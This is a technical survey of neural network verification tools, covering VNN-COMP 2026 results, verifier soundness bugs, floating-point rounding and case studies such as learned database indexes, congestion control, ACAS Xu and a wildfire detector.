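| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

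Many of the eight false counterexamples are attributed to numerical tolerances. Several tools reported a counterexample when the perturbation radius ε was only 99.9% of the distance to the nearest real one. This kind of error can make a robust network appear non-robust, but it does not cause a tool to certify a network that isn't robust.

A more dangerous bug appeared when they set ε slightly above that distance, so that the property was false. In a preliminary step, one widely used verifier, which they do not name, checked each alternative class in turn but returned only the last result. If class 0 could win but the last class on the list could not, the tool reported that the network was robust. The developers fixed the code after Troxell and colleagues reported the bug.

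The label "provably robust" is too strong for part of this collection. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, the evidence is a numerical search from 50 starting points that found no violation. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of them robust, but the search is still the only evidence for the other six.

### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track, from eight of the 13 tools. An answer is unsupported if the tool reports a counterexample but does not supply a valid one.

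| Tool | Wrong or unsupported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's high error total has a fairly harmless explanation. According to its developer, a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this account. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, and its 661 errors on safeNLP nearly match the 662 false properties in that benchmark, so the search itself probably worked.

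NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. The safeNLP benchmark has 418 true properties, and NeuralSAT got credit for proving 390 of them, so at most 28 of its 86 errors concern true properties and at least 58 concern false ones. On the false ones, it either claimed a proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof would be far worse for a user, but the totals do not show how many errors were of each kind.

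ACT correctly proved all 64 true properties in the distribution shift benchmark, so its seven errors there all concern false ones. To guard against faulty bounds, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. This check takes little compute and would expose many coding errors, but it can miss a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs.

The absence of a penalty is weak evidence that a proof is right. SobolBox, which infers its UNSAT answers from samples, got credit for nine proofs on the image generation benchmark, although no other tool had more than eight. The extra one counted because nobody produced a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the reference for benchmarks that have them.

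### Rounding and the program that actually runs

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format has 53 binary digits of precision, so just above 2^53 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2^53 gives a number that does not fit, and the computer rounds it back to 2^53. As a result,

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

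if the computer works from left to right. In the 32-bit format, the same thing happens at 2^24.

Each neuron adds up many products, and the order in which a computer adds them depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images it handles at once. The same network file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. It is practically sound if its proofs hold for every output that the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic gives theoretical soundness but not practical soundness.

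They prove two results about interval bounds computed by a verifier that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. The interval always contains the exact value. It also contains the deployed program's result if the verifier and the program use the same precision, rounding and order of operations. For example, if the verifier computes the sum above in the order 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, it gets the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that a program computes in that order.

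If the verifier adds in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, every step is exact and the interval contains only 1, the ideal sum. But a program that computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision returns 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the program may add in any order. Sorting the numbers by size does not solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. CROWN-style bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

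To test real tools, they altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it behaves normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. Its accuracy was 98.11% in some and 0.11% in others. They made two versions that depend on numerical precision, one that misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic and one that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic, and three of increasing difficulty that depend on the order of operations. They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. For the precision test, each configuration got the version that misbehaves at the precision the verifier itself did not use:

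- All ten missed the change that depends on precision.
- All ten detected the easiest order-dependent change.
- Six missed the change of medium difficulty, including every configuration of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both of which are part of α,β-CROWN.
- All ten missed the hardest change.

Four configurations, based on DeepPoly and DeepZ, detected the medium-difficulty change. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because those tools may have used wider intervals or a different order of addition.

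These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and the hardest one never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested. Rounding differences in an ordinary network are usually tiny and matter only when two classes have almost the same score. But the experiment shows that a proof about a network file from an untrusted source may not apply to the program that runs the file.

Engineers who control the deployment can close much of this gap. They can keep the hardware, the software and the order of operations the same on every run, and have the verifier follow the same steps. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value with the same number of digits after the point, so the rounding error has a known limit. Both options restrict the choice of hardware and may rule out fast parallel processing on a GPU.

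Some developers say their tools already handle rounding. PyRAT's team claims floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU, though the team chose a GPU machine for the competition. DeepPoly's and DeepZ's developers made similar claims, but both tools missed two of the four changes that Szász and colleagues tested them on. Such a claim is useful only if it specifies which program's rounding it covers.

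### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also affects SAT verdicts. In a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) explains that some inputs violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore computed the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one. Only the fifth and sixth tools swapped places in the ranking.

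A tolerance can do harm by changing which inputs count as counterexamples. The earlier example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), has a maximum of exactly 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the query is to find an input with y ≥ 2.00005. None exists, so the right answer is UNSAT. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 passes as a counterexample because its output of 2 is within 0.0001 of the threshold. A judge who allows the tolerance would have to accept both a proof of UNSAT and this counterexample.

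The 2026 rules divide counterexamples into two groups. In both, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on that input with one fixed version of the standard software, on a CPU, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the result violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any competing proof. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool still gets full points, but other tools keep their points for proving the property.

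Tools that give contradictory answers can therefore both score. On a cruise-control benchmark of 50 instances in the extended track, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance counted as both proved and refuted. The rule is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but an engineer would need to know which answer holds on the hardware in use. The organisers' reference run also rounds its numbers, so it cannot show which answer is correct for the network in exact arithmetic.

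### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could support an UNSAT verdict with a proof, much as it supports a SAT verdict with a counterexample. A small, separate program would then check the proof, and users would have to trust only that checker.

Troxell and colleagues classify verifiers by the mathematical evidence they build up. For branch and bound, this is a list of cases that together cover the whole input set, with a bound for each. The proof that y ≤ 2.5 for the example network needs three cases, where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2:

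| Case | Formula for y | Limits to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 < 0 | y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0 | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The proof consists of the splits and the multipliers, such as "half" and "twice". The checker confirms that the cases leave no gap, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums give the stated results. In the first case it must also confirm the triangle bound on the second neuron, which depends on z2 lying between −2 and 2. The checker does not need to search, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

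Such a checker would have caught the bug in the handling of alternatives, because the proof would have had no entry for class 0. It would have caught the average pooling bug only if it computed the layer's effect independently and correctly. If it used the same faulty code to read the network, it would have accepted the same false bound.

Much of the information for a proof already exists when a verifier finishes. For example, the β values that α,β-CROWN tunes are multipliers that a proof can use. The main burdens are storing and checking the proof, and both grow with the number of cases. For the search trees that Ren and colleagues observed, a proof would have roughly 80 to 1,300 entries, one for each finished case, since about half of the subproblems in such a tree are finished cases. Each entry for an image network may need thousands of multipliers.

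Zhou and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Omri Isac and others that produces proofs that can be checked independently. They note that it works with only one verifier, so it cannot be used to test the rest. Ladner and colleagues cite newer work, including *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* from developers of NeuralSAT. They name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

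Even a proof that passes an exact check applies only to the ideal network, which computes without rounding. To cover the deployed program, the proof's bounds would also have to allow for every rounding step the program performs.

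## Case studies of learned parts in software systems

Databases, video players and network protocols make many small decisions using hand-written rules. Researchers have trained neural networks to make some of these decisions instead. Lin, He and colleagues (2024) collected six such networks in *NN4SysBench* and wrote specifications for them. They note that learned components often do better on average than the code they replace, but few are in use, largely because developers cannot tell what a network will do with an unfamiliar input.

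Each of the six comes in two versions. The first keeps the original design and the specification one would ideally check. Lin and colleagues made the second by changing the network, the specification or both until existing verifiers could handle them.

| Learned part | Specification | Main change for the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Database index | The predicted position is within a fixed error | One network replaces a tree of networks |
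| Row-count estimator | The estimate is close to the true count; a wider query gets a larger estimate | Two copies of the network, side by side |
| Bitrate selector for video | Never the worst quality in good conditions or the best in bad ones; better conditions mean better quality | Simpler layers; two copies side by side |
| Congestion controller | The sending rate does not fall in good conditions or rise in bad ones; it eventually rises once conditions improve | Several copies in a row |
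| Bloom filter, which tests whether an item belongs to a set | Limits on the rates of false positives and false negatives | Input space cut into 10,000 cells |
| Job scheduler | No job starts before the jobs it depends on; asking for more resources never gets a job scheduled earlier | Simpler layers |

### A database index

A database uses an index to find records. Given a key, such as an order number, the index returns a position in a sorted list. A learned index is a network that predicts this position. Its predictions are slightly off, so the database also searches the neighbouring entries. This search is fast only if the error has a known limit E.

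For keys stored in the database, a program can find this limit without a verifier by running the network on each of the finitely many keys and recording the largest error. Proofs matter for keys that are not stored. For example, a query may ask for all orders after number 5,000 when no order has that number, and the index must still lead to the right place. Lin and colleagues warn that a learned index may return a position far from the correct one for such a key.

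Their specification is a list of entries, each pairing an interval of keys with an interval of allowed positions. For example, if the neighbouring keys 20 and 40 are at positions 1 and 2, an entry could require a prediction between 1 − E and 2 + E for every key from 20 to 40. The data set has 150,000 keys, and the specification has about as many entries.

Each entry is easy to check because the network has only one input, so the total work depends mostly on the number of entries. Lin and colleagues tested three versions of the specification that differ only in length. On the smaller of two index networks, which has 33,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN took an average of 3, 7 and 73 seconds for the three versions.

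They also suggest a much shorter specification, which combines an error limit for stored keys with monotonicity, the requirement that a larger key never gets a smaller position. Suppose that a key k lies between the stored keys a and b. If the network f is monotone, then

position of a − E ≤ f(a) ≤ f(k) ≤ f(b) ≤ position of b + E

so the prediction for k is also close to the right place. A program can check the stored keys by running the network, which leaves only monotonicity for the verifier.

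### One network in place of a tree

The original learned index, published in 2018, is a tree of networks. The first network makes a rough prediction of a row's position, which selects the second-stage network that makes the final prediction. In a table of 1,000 rows with ten second-stage networks, a rough prediction of 437 might select the network for rows 400 to 499.

Verifiers could not handle this switch from one network to another, so Lin and colleagues trained a single, larger network to do the whole job. They note that such a network needs more computation and is harder to train than the tree. To make the larger network accurate enough, they borrowed training methods from an earlier project on verified networks for computer systems.

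A proof about the replacement does not carry over to the original, because the two have different weights and can make different errors on the same key. Counterexamples do not carry over either. Lin and colleagues, who retrained all their networks, state that a violation in one of them does not necessarily mean that the original system is unsafe. The proofs do show that a network can learn this task within an error limit that current tools can prove.

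VNN-LIB 2.0 could bring the proofs closer to the original tree of networks. For each second-stage network, an engineer could write a query about it and the first network, such as "find a key for which the first network's output is between 400 and 500 and the second network's output is wrong by more than E". If every query is UNSAT, the whole tree meets the error limit. The number of queries grows with the number of second-stage networks, but each second-stage network can be small. The 2026 competition still used the single network.

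### Row counts and video quality

Before a database runs a complicated query, it estimates how many rows each part will return and uses these estimates to choose an efficient order of steps. A bad estimate makes the query slow, but the result is still correct. The learned estimators in the benchmark take a query encoded as 154 numbers, and the largest has about 25 million parameters.

One specification requires the estimate to be close to the true count, which has to be obtained by running the query. The other, which needs no data, requires that the estimate not go down when the range of a query widens, for example from "films up to 2010" to "films up to 2020", because widening the range can only add rows.

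Like Boetius and Leue, Lin and colleagues checked this by joining two copies of the network. They then subtracted one output from the other. A typical query takes two searches that are identical except for the year, one before 2015 and one after, and checks whether the difference can have the wrong sign. It does not cover pairs like 1990 and 2000, where both years are on the same side of 2015.

Video players download a film in short pieces and pick a quality for each one. This benchmark is based on Pensieve, a learned system that chooses among six bitrates from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. Its inputs include recent download speeds and the amount of video already stored in the player.

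Monotonicity took longer to check here than the simpler rules about good and bad conditions. For the largest bitrate network, α,β-CROWN took about 9 seconds on average to check monotonicity and 6 to check the simpler rules.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two index networks, four row-count estimators and five bitrate selectors, with 194 instances in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved all 194, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. No other tool proved more than 37.

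Every property in this benchmark is therefore true, but this is weak evidence that learned database components usually behave well, because Lin and colleagues trained the networks themselves and adjusted both the networks and the specifications to get a suitable range of difficulty.

The Bloom filter was not part of the competition, but it shows how to verify a requirement that allows some errors. Its input is a location on a map. Lin and colleagues divided the map into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, ran a verifier on each cell and used the share of proved cells as the probability that the filter is right. This figure is conservative because one bad point makes a whole cell fail. It also measures area, not how often people look up each location, so if most lookups concern a few cities, a filter could be correct on 99% of the map and still be wrong for many users.

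### Congestion control

When a computer sends data over the internet, a controller sets the sending rate. If the rate is too high, queues build up along the route and data gets lost, and if it is too low, capacity goes unused. *CCLab* (2026), a project that tests both learned and hand-written controllers with adversarial inputs, describes several learned designs. One of them, Aurora, adjusts the sending rate based on a history of delays, throughput and losses.

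In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) used a tool named whiRL to apply formal verification to learned systems for congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling. They proved that the systems meet some natural requirements and found specific scenarios in which they violate others. Lin and colleagues cite this work for the finding that a learned video system may pick the worst bitrate even when network conditions are good.

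Some requirements concern one decision, such as "do not lower the rate when conditions are good", while others concern several steps. For example, the sender should eventually speed up after congestion clears, but it may reasonably wait for a few good readings first. Lin and colleagues expressed this requirement as Eliyahu and colleagues had, by chaining k copies of the network and passing each copy's output to the next along with new observations. They then checked whether the last copy could fail to raise the rate after k steps of good conditions.

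"Eventually" has no deadline, so the choice of k matters. After a counterexample for k = 5, the sender might still speed up at step 6. A proof for k = 5 also applies to longer runs if it covers every possible starting history. Any five consecutive good steps in a longer run then count as a run of their own, so the sender raises its rate at the fifth good step and at every later one until conditions get worse.

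This approach lets the new observations take any values within the range that counts as good, even in sequences that no real connection could produce, because it does not simulate traffic. A proof therefore covers every connection whose readings stay in the range. A counterexample may be impossible in practice, for instance if data would have to arrive faster than the sender sent it. Ruling out such cases would require a model of the connection.

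The congestion networks have only 600 to 4,100 parameters. Marabou settled single decisions and comparisons of two decisions in less than a quarter of a second on average. It could not handle the chains, which α,β-CROWN settled in 2 to 4 seconds. On the smallest network, every property in one group of ten was true and every property in another was false, but this network was again a retrained copy of Aurora.

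### Training a controller towards a property

A counterexample does not repair a controller, and a retrained one may fail again in another way. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, therefore used a verifier during training. They started from Orca, a controller that leaves most of the work to a standard hand-written algorithm, TCP Cubic. Cubic computes a window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once, and Orca's network periodically corrects it:

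new window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The network's output a lies between −1 and 1, so it can cut the window to a quarter or make it four times as large.

In simulations, Yang and colleagues found two problems with Orca. When they added random noise of up to 5% to the delay readings, Orca sometimes kept the window small even though delays were low, which left much of the connection unused. In another run, without noise, Cubic proposed windows above 100 and Orca kept cutting them to below 50 for a long time. By the formula, a was therefore below −0.5, even though queues were short and the window should have been larger.

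A verdict of "proved" or "not proved" is of little use for training, because an untrained controller fails almost every time and the verdict does not show which changes help. Yang and colleagues instead used interval bounds to compute the range of possible outputs and measured how far it extended beyond the allowed range. Suppose the output a must not be positive when delays are high. If the computed range is −0.4 to 0.3, it exceeds the limit by 0.3. A training step that lowers the upper end to 0.1 counts as progress, although the property is still unproved. They added this measure to Orca's usual reward for high throughput and low delay.

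In test runs, the controller trained for good performance reduced 95th-percentile queueing delay (the level that only the worst 5% of delays exceed) by up to 78% compared with Orca. It used about as much of the available bandwidth as Orca did.

Each proof covers only one decision based on recent observations, so none shows that delays will stay short. Yang and colleagues also report proofs for large parts of the input space, but not all of it. When a property mentions only delay, their verifier lets delay vary and fixes the other inputs, such as throughput and losses, at particular values, so the proof does not apply to the same delay with a different loss rate.

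The project's later version, *Canopy*, keeps the same approach and also uses the verifier to evaluate finished controllers on worst-case inputs.

### Malware classification

MalBeWare, a VNN-COMP benchmark, has three networks that classify malicious programs. Each network has about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 150 instances, proving 121 and finding counterexamples for the other 29.

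The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their report, so what these proofs mean for security is less clear than the score. The size of the networks is consistent with a common way to classify malware, which treats a program's bytes as the brightness values of a picture. If the networks work this way, a small change in brightness is a poor model of an attack, because raising a byte by one can change an instruction and break the program. An attacker would more likely insert unused bytes, which shifts everything after them and changes many values by a large amount. A proof for small changes would not cover this.

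### A text filter

safeNLP is a benchmark for filters that recognise sensitive questions to a chatbot. Its two data sets contain questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully, and medical queries, where bad advice could cause harm.

The benchmark's creators, Marco Casadio and colleagues, built each specification from one sentence that the filter should recognise:

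- They generated variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases.
- They used a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn the variants into vectors, which have 30 numbers each in the benchmark.
- They drew the smallest box that contains all these vectors, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 numbers.
- The specification requires the filter to recognise every point in the box.

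The filter is a small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its creators had trained it to resist attacks within such boxes, but in 61% of the 1,080 boxes in VNN-COMP 2026, it fails on at least one point.

The share of sentences with a paraphrase that gets past the filter may be lower than 61%, because many points in the box around a sentence's paraphrases may match no sentence. A counterexample at such a point is harmless because no user can type it. For example, if vectors had only two numbers and two paraphrases were at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are far from both. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners, so even a hundred paraphrases leave almost all of it empty.

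Conversely, an unrelated sentence could have its vector inside the box, at (1, 0) for example. This is worse because if the verifier proves that the filter recognises every point in the box, it also proves that the filter gets the unrelated sentence wrong.

Two measurements would show how well the boxes capture meaning. One is the share of new paraphrases whose vectors fall inside the right box, using paraphrases written by people who did not help build the boxes. The other is the share of boxes that contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning. The competition scores include neither measurement because they count only proofs and counterexamples. Both measurements also depend on Sentence-BERT, which the proofs do not cover.

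The specifications have another gap, which is easier to close. All 1,080 require the filter to flag sentences, so a filter that flags every sentence would satisfy them. To close the gap, the developers also have to measure how often the filter flags harmless sentences.

### Why software specifications are often clearer

The correct position of a record, unlike the content of a photograph, is easy to define because an ordinary program can look it up. The meaning of a query requires a row-count estimator to be monotone, and a scheduler must respect the order of jobs because some jobs need the output of others. Like the rules for ACAS Xu, these requirements need no example points and no ε. Developers can also enforce some of them without a proof, for example by making a scheduler reject any choice that breaks the order of jobs.

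Part of this clarity depends on the data staying the same. Inserting a record moves every later record by one position, so after m insertions or deletions, a proven error limit of E becomes E + m. A busy database would soon have to retrain the network or widen its search. A proof of monotonicity stays valid when the data changes, but monotonicity is a weak requirement on its own, since an estimator that always gives the same number satisfies it.

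Bitrate selection and congestion control have clear inputs but less clear goals. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which delays count as "good conditions". A video player that always picks medium quality also satisfies the rules against the worst and best choices. Lin and colleagues describe many of their specifications as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey", and they consider how to design good specifications for such systems an open question.

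The individual numbers in a sentence vector have no meaning that an engineer can check, unlike a delay in milliseconds. safeNLP therefore had to use regions built around examples, as researchers do for photographs.

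## Case studies of perception and advisory networks in vehicles

Researchers have verified two main kinds of network in vehicles. Advisory networks take a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and recommend a manoeuvre, so engineers can write requirements for them directly in feet and degrees. Perception networks identify what is in an image. Before writing requirements for these, engineers have to describe how a change in the world alters the pixels, but many image benchmarks omit this description.

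### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that recommends horizontal turns to unmanned aircraft. Its designers treated each encounter as a decision problem with uncertain sensor readings and computed the advice that best balances the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts. They stored the results in a lookup table.

According to Katz and colleagues, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore trained a network to reproduce it, and later switched to 45 networks to make lookups faster. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

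Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them determine which network to use. These are the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The other five are the inputs to each network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
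- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each network has 300 neurons and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

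### Ten properties, then and now

Before the networks existed, engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. For the networks, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that each cover a whole region of inputs. Property 3 concerns an intruder flying straight at the aircraft:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960,

then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

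Property 8 concerns an intruder that is behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction. It applies to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation:

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200,

then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score

The table gives Katz and colleagues' 2017 results with Reluplex, including total running times, and the results of the three tools that solved every query in VNN-COMP 2026. COC stands for "clear of conflict".

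| Property | Requirement | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for COC is at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts; 110 hours | 45 proved |
| 2 | Same situation: COC does not have the worst score | 1 proved, 35 refuted; 23 hours | 6 proved, 39 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 proved; 8 hours | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not COC | 42 proved; 3.5 hours | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
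| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved; 5 hours | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away: COC | Proved; 50 hours | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout | Refuted |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": weak left or COC | Refuted; 11 hours | Refuted |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | Proved; 28 hours | Proved |
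| 10 | Intruder far away, after "strong left": COC | Proved; 5.5 hours | Proved |

Ladner and colleagues number the 186 queries without naming the properties. The split in the last column assumes that the numbers follow the order of the properties and networks. This assumption fits the 2017 verdicts except on property 2, which the 2026 tools refute on 34 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, one fewer than in 2017. Rounding may explain the difference, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and its developers did not claim full soundness for it.

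Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex took 50 hours on property 6, while Vibecheck proved it in 8.4 seconds on a machine with a GPU. α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex could not settle. This counterexample shows that the network can advise a strong turn even when the aircraft will stay at different heights for another 100 seconds.

Most of the 47 refuted queries do not reveal a fault. Katz and colleagues judged failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This explains 34 of the 39 failures of that property. The other five are in networks whose previous advisory was already "clear of conflict", which the 2017 study did not test for this property. The six failures of properties 3 and 4 are in three networks that Katz and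 colleagues deliberately left out. Those networks cover situations where the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer.

### Why ACAS Xu suited verification, and what the proofs leave out

ACAS Xu has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and its networks can be checked against the lookup table, whereas there is usually no such reference for a photograph. When Reluplex found the counterexample to property 8, Katz and colleagues could confirm that the network disagreed with the table. The same disagreement had already appeared in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network to remove it.

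Local robustness worked less well as a specification for these networks. Katz and colleagues tested one network around five arbitrary points. It was robust within a distance of 0.1 around three points but not the other two. They concluded that engineers would have to choose an acceptable distance for each point separately.

All ten properties are open-loop, and property 3 implies little about collisions. It applies to aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet (7 metres) sideways in that time, so a network can satisfy property 3 and still give its warning far too late. The property also covers only about one forty-millionth of the input space, measured against the full ranges in property 7.

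Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found encounters that end in a collision. The networks come from an early prototype, so neither the proofs nor the collisions are direct evidence about a system in service.

### A wildfire detector

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, took much the same approach to a perception system, writing requirements in terms of a few physical quantities. The project is a collaboration between the company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The system, which Elbit is considering for use on aircraft, looks for wildfires with an infrared camera. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, compares two small images of each spot, one from an earlier frame and one from the current frame,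 and gives a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The study covers only the second network, so the proofs don't cover fires that the first one misses.

The input consists of two images of 25 by 25 pixels, or 1,250 numbers in total. To create test cases, the team added artificial fire signals to real recordings without fires.

Their first requirement is that confidence should not fall as a fire gets stronger. They wrote it as

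f ≥ f, for all s from 1 to 2

where s is the strength of the fire. Each query has a fixed background and fire pattern, so s is the only quantity that varies. To express this in a form that verifiers accept, the team put an extra layer in front of the detector. The layer takes s as its input and outputs the full image, using the fire pattern as its weights and the background as its biases. For example, with three pixels, a background of (10, 12, 11) and a fire pattern of (0, 4, 1), the layer outputs (10, 12 + 4s, 11 + s). The verifier then has a query with one input instead of 1,250.

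α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 queries within five minutes each. It proved 1,134 of them (56.39%) and refuted 877 (43.61%). The high failure rate does not mean that the system misses 44% of fires. A query fails if confidence drops at all, even from 0.99 to 0.98, and Refaeli and colleagues do not report how large the drops were. Some failures could even be rounding errors, because the two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1.

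A proof also does not establish full monotonicity, because the requirement compares each strength only with s = 1. Confidence may rise and then fall again as long as it stays above its starting value. Still, the failures are a reason not to assume that networks learn such relationships by themselves. In VNN-COMP 2026, tools found counterexamples to all 50 queries in the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark, which supports the same conclusion if the benchmark tests monotonicity, as its name suggests.

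### Blur in the sensor

Refaeli and colleagues also required the detector to keep working when the camera blurs the image. From far away, a new fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over 5 by 5 pixels. The exact pattern varies between individual cameras because of small manufacturing differences. Four numbers describe the pattern: the horizontal and vertical position of the fire within the central pixel, the amount of blur and the strength of the fire. The score must stay at or above the alert threshold for every allowed combination of the four.

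The camera's manufacturer supplied a function that computes the blur, but it uses operations that verifiers do not support. The team therefore trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to approximate the function. This network takes the four numbers and outputs 25 pixel values. A fixed layer inserts these values into the background, and the detector processes the resulting image. The verifier treats the whole chain as one network with four inputs.

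These queries were much harder. With a limit of four hours per query on a GPU, α,β-CROWN proved 548, refuted 212 and timed out on 1,251. Refaeli and colleagues give the total as both 1,698 and 2,011, but the three results add up to 2,011. Their average of 2,188 seconds per query counts each timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as the full four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours.

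The 212 counterexamples are more worrying than the drops in confidence, because each describes a fire that the detector would miss. The team had chosen the minimum fire strength by testing random cases until the detector performed satisfactorily, so the verifier found failures that those tests had not ruled out. The verifier took 43.5 seconds on average to find a counterexample, compared with 2.2 hours to complete a proof.

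All these results depend on the network that imitates the blur, which the team did not verify. On separate test data, its errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but it could still make a larger error at some untested combination of the four numbers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the manufacturer's function on the same four numbers and passing the result to the detector. A proof could account for the imitation error by bounding it and letting each of the 25 pixels vary by that amount, but this would add 25 inputs to an already difficult query. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the blur network in future work.

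### Pixel noise and camera movement

Most image benchmarks in VNN-COMP let each pixel vary independently, which avoids the need for a sensor model.

The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks for German road signs, with 2,700 to 12,288 input values. It uses three images per network and allows every input value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. No tool could prove any of the 45 resulting queries.

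Besides adversarial examples, the benchmark's creators list shade, faded colours, changes of perspective and partly hidden signs as difficulties, none of which resembles faint independent noise. A larger problem is that accuracy falls on signs from other countries. They report that the network for the biggest images correctly classifies 96.45% of German test signs, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though they compared only types of sign that the countries share. A car that crosses a border would meet this change, but no query in the benchmark covers it.

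The YOLO benchmark also uses pixel noise, but the network has to locate objects as well as classify them. It divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes. The specification requires that, under the noise, at least one box still has the right label with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries, and no tool found a counterexample. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the specification does not limit where that box is, so a detector could satisfy it while placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

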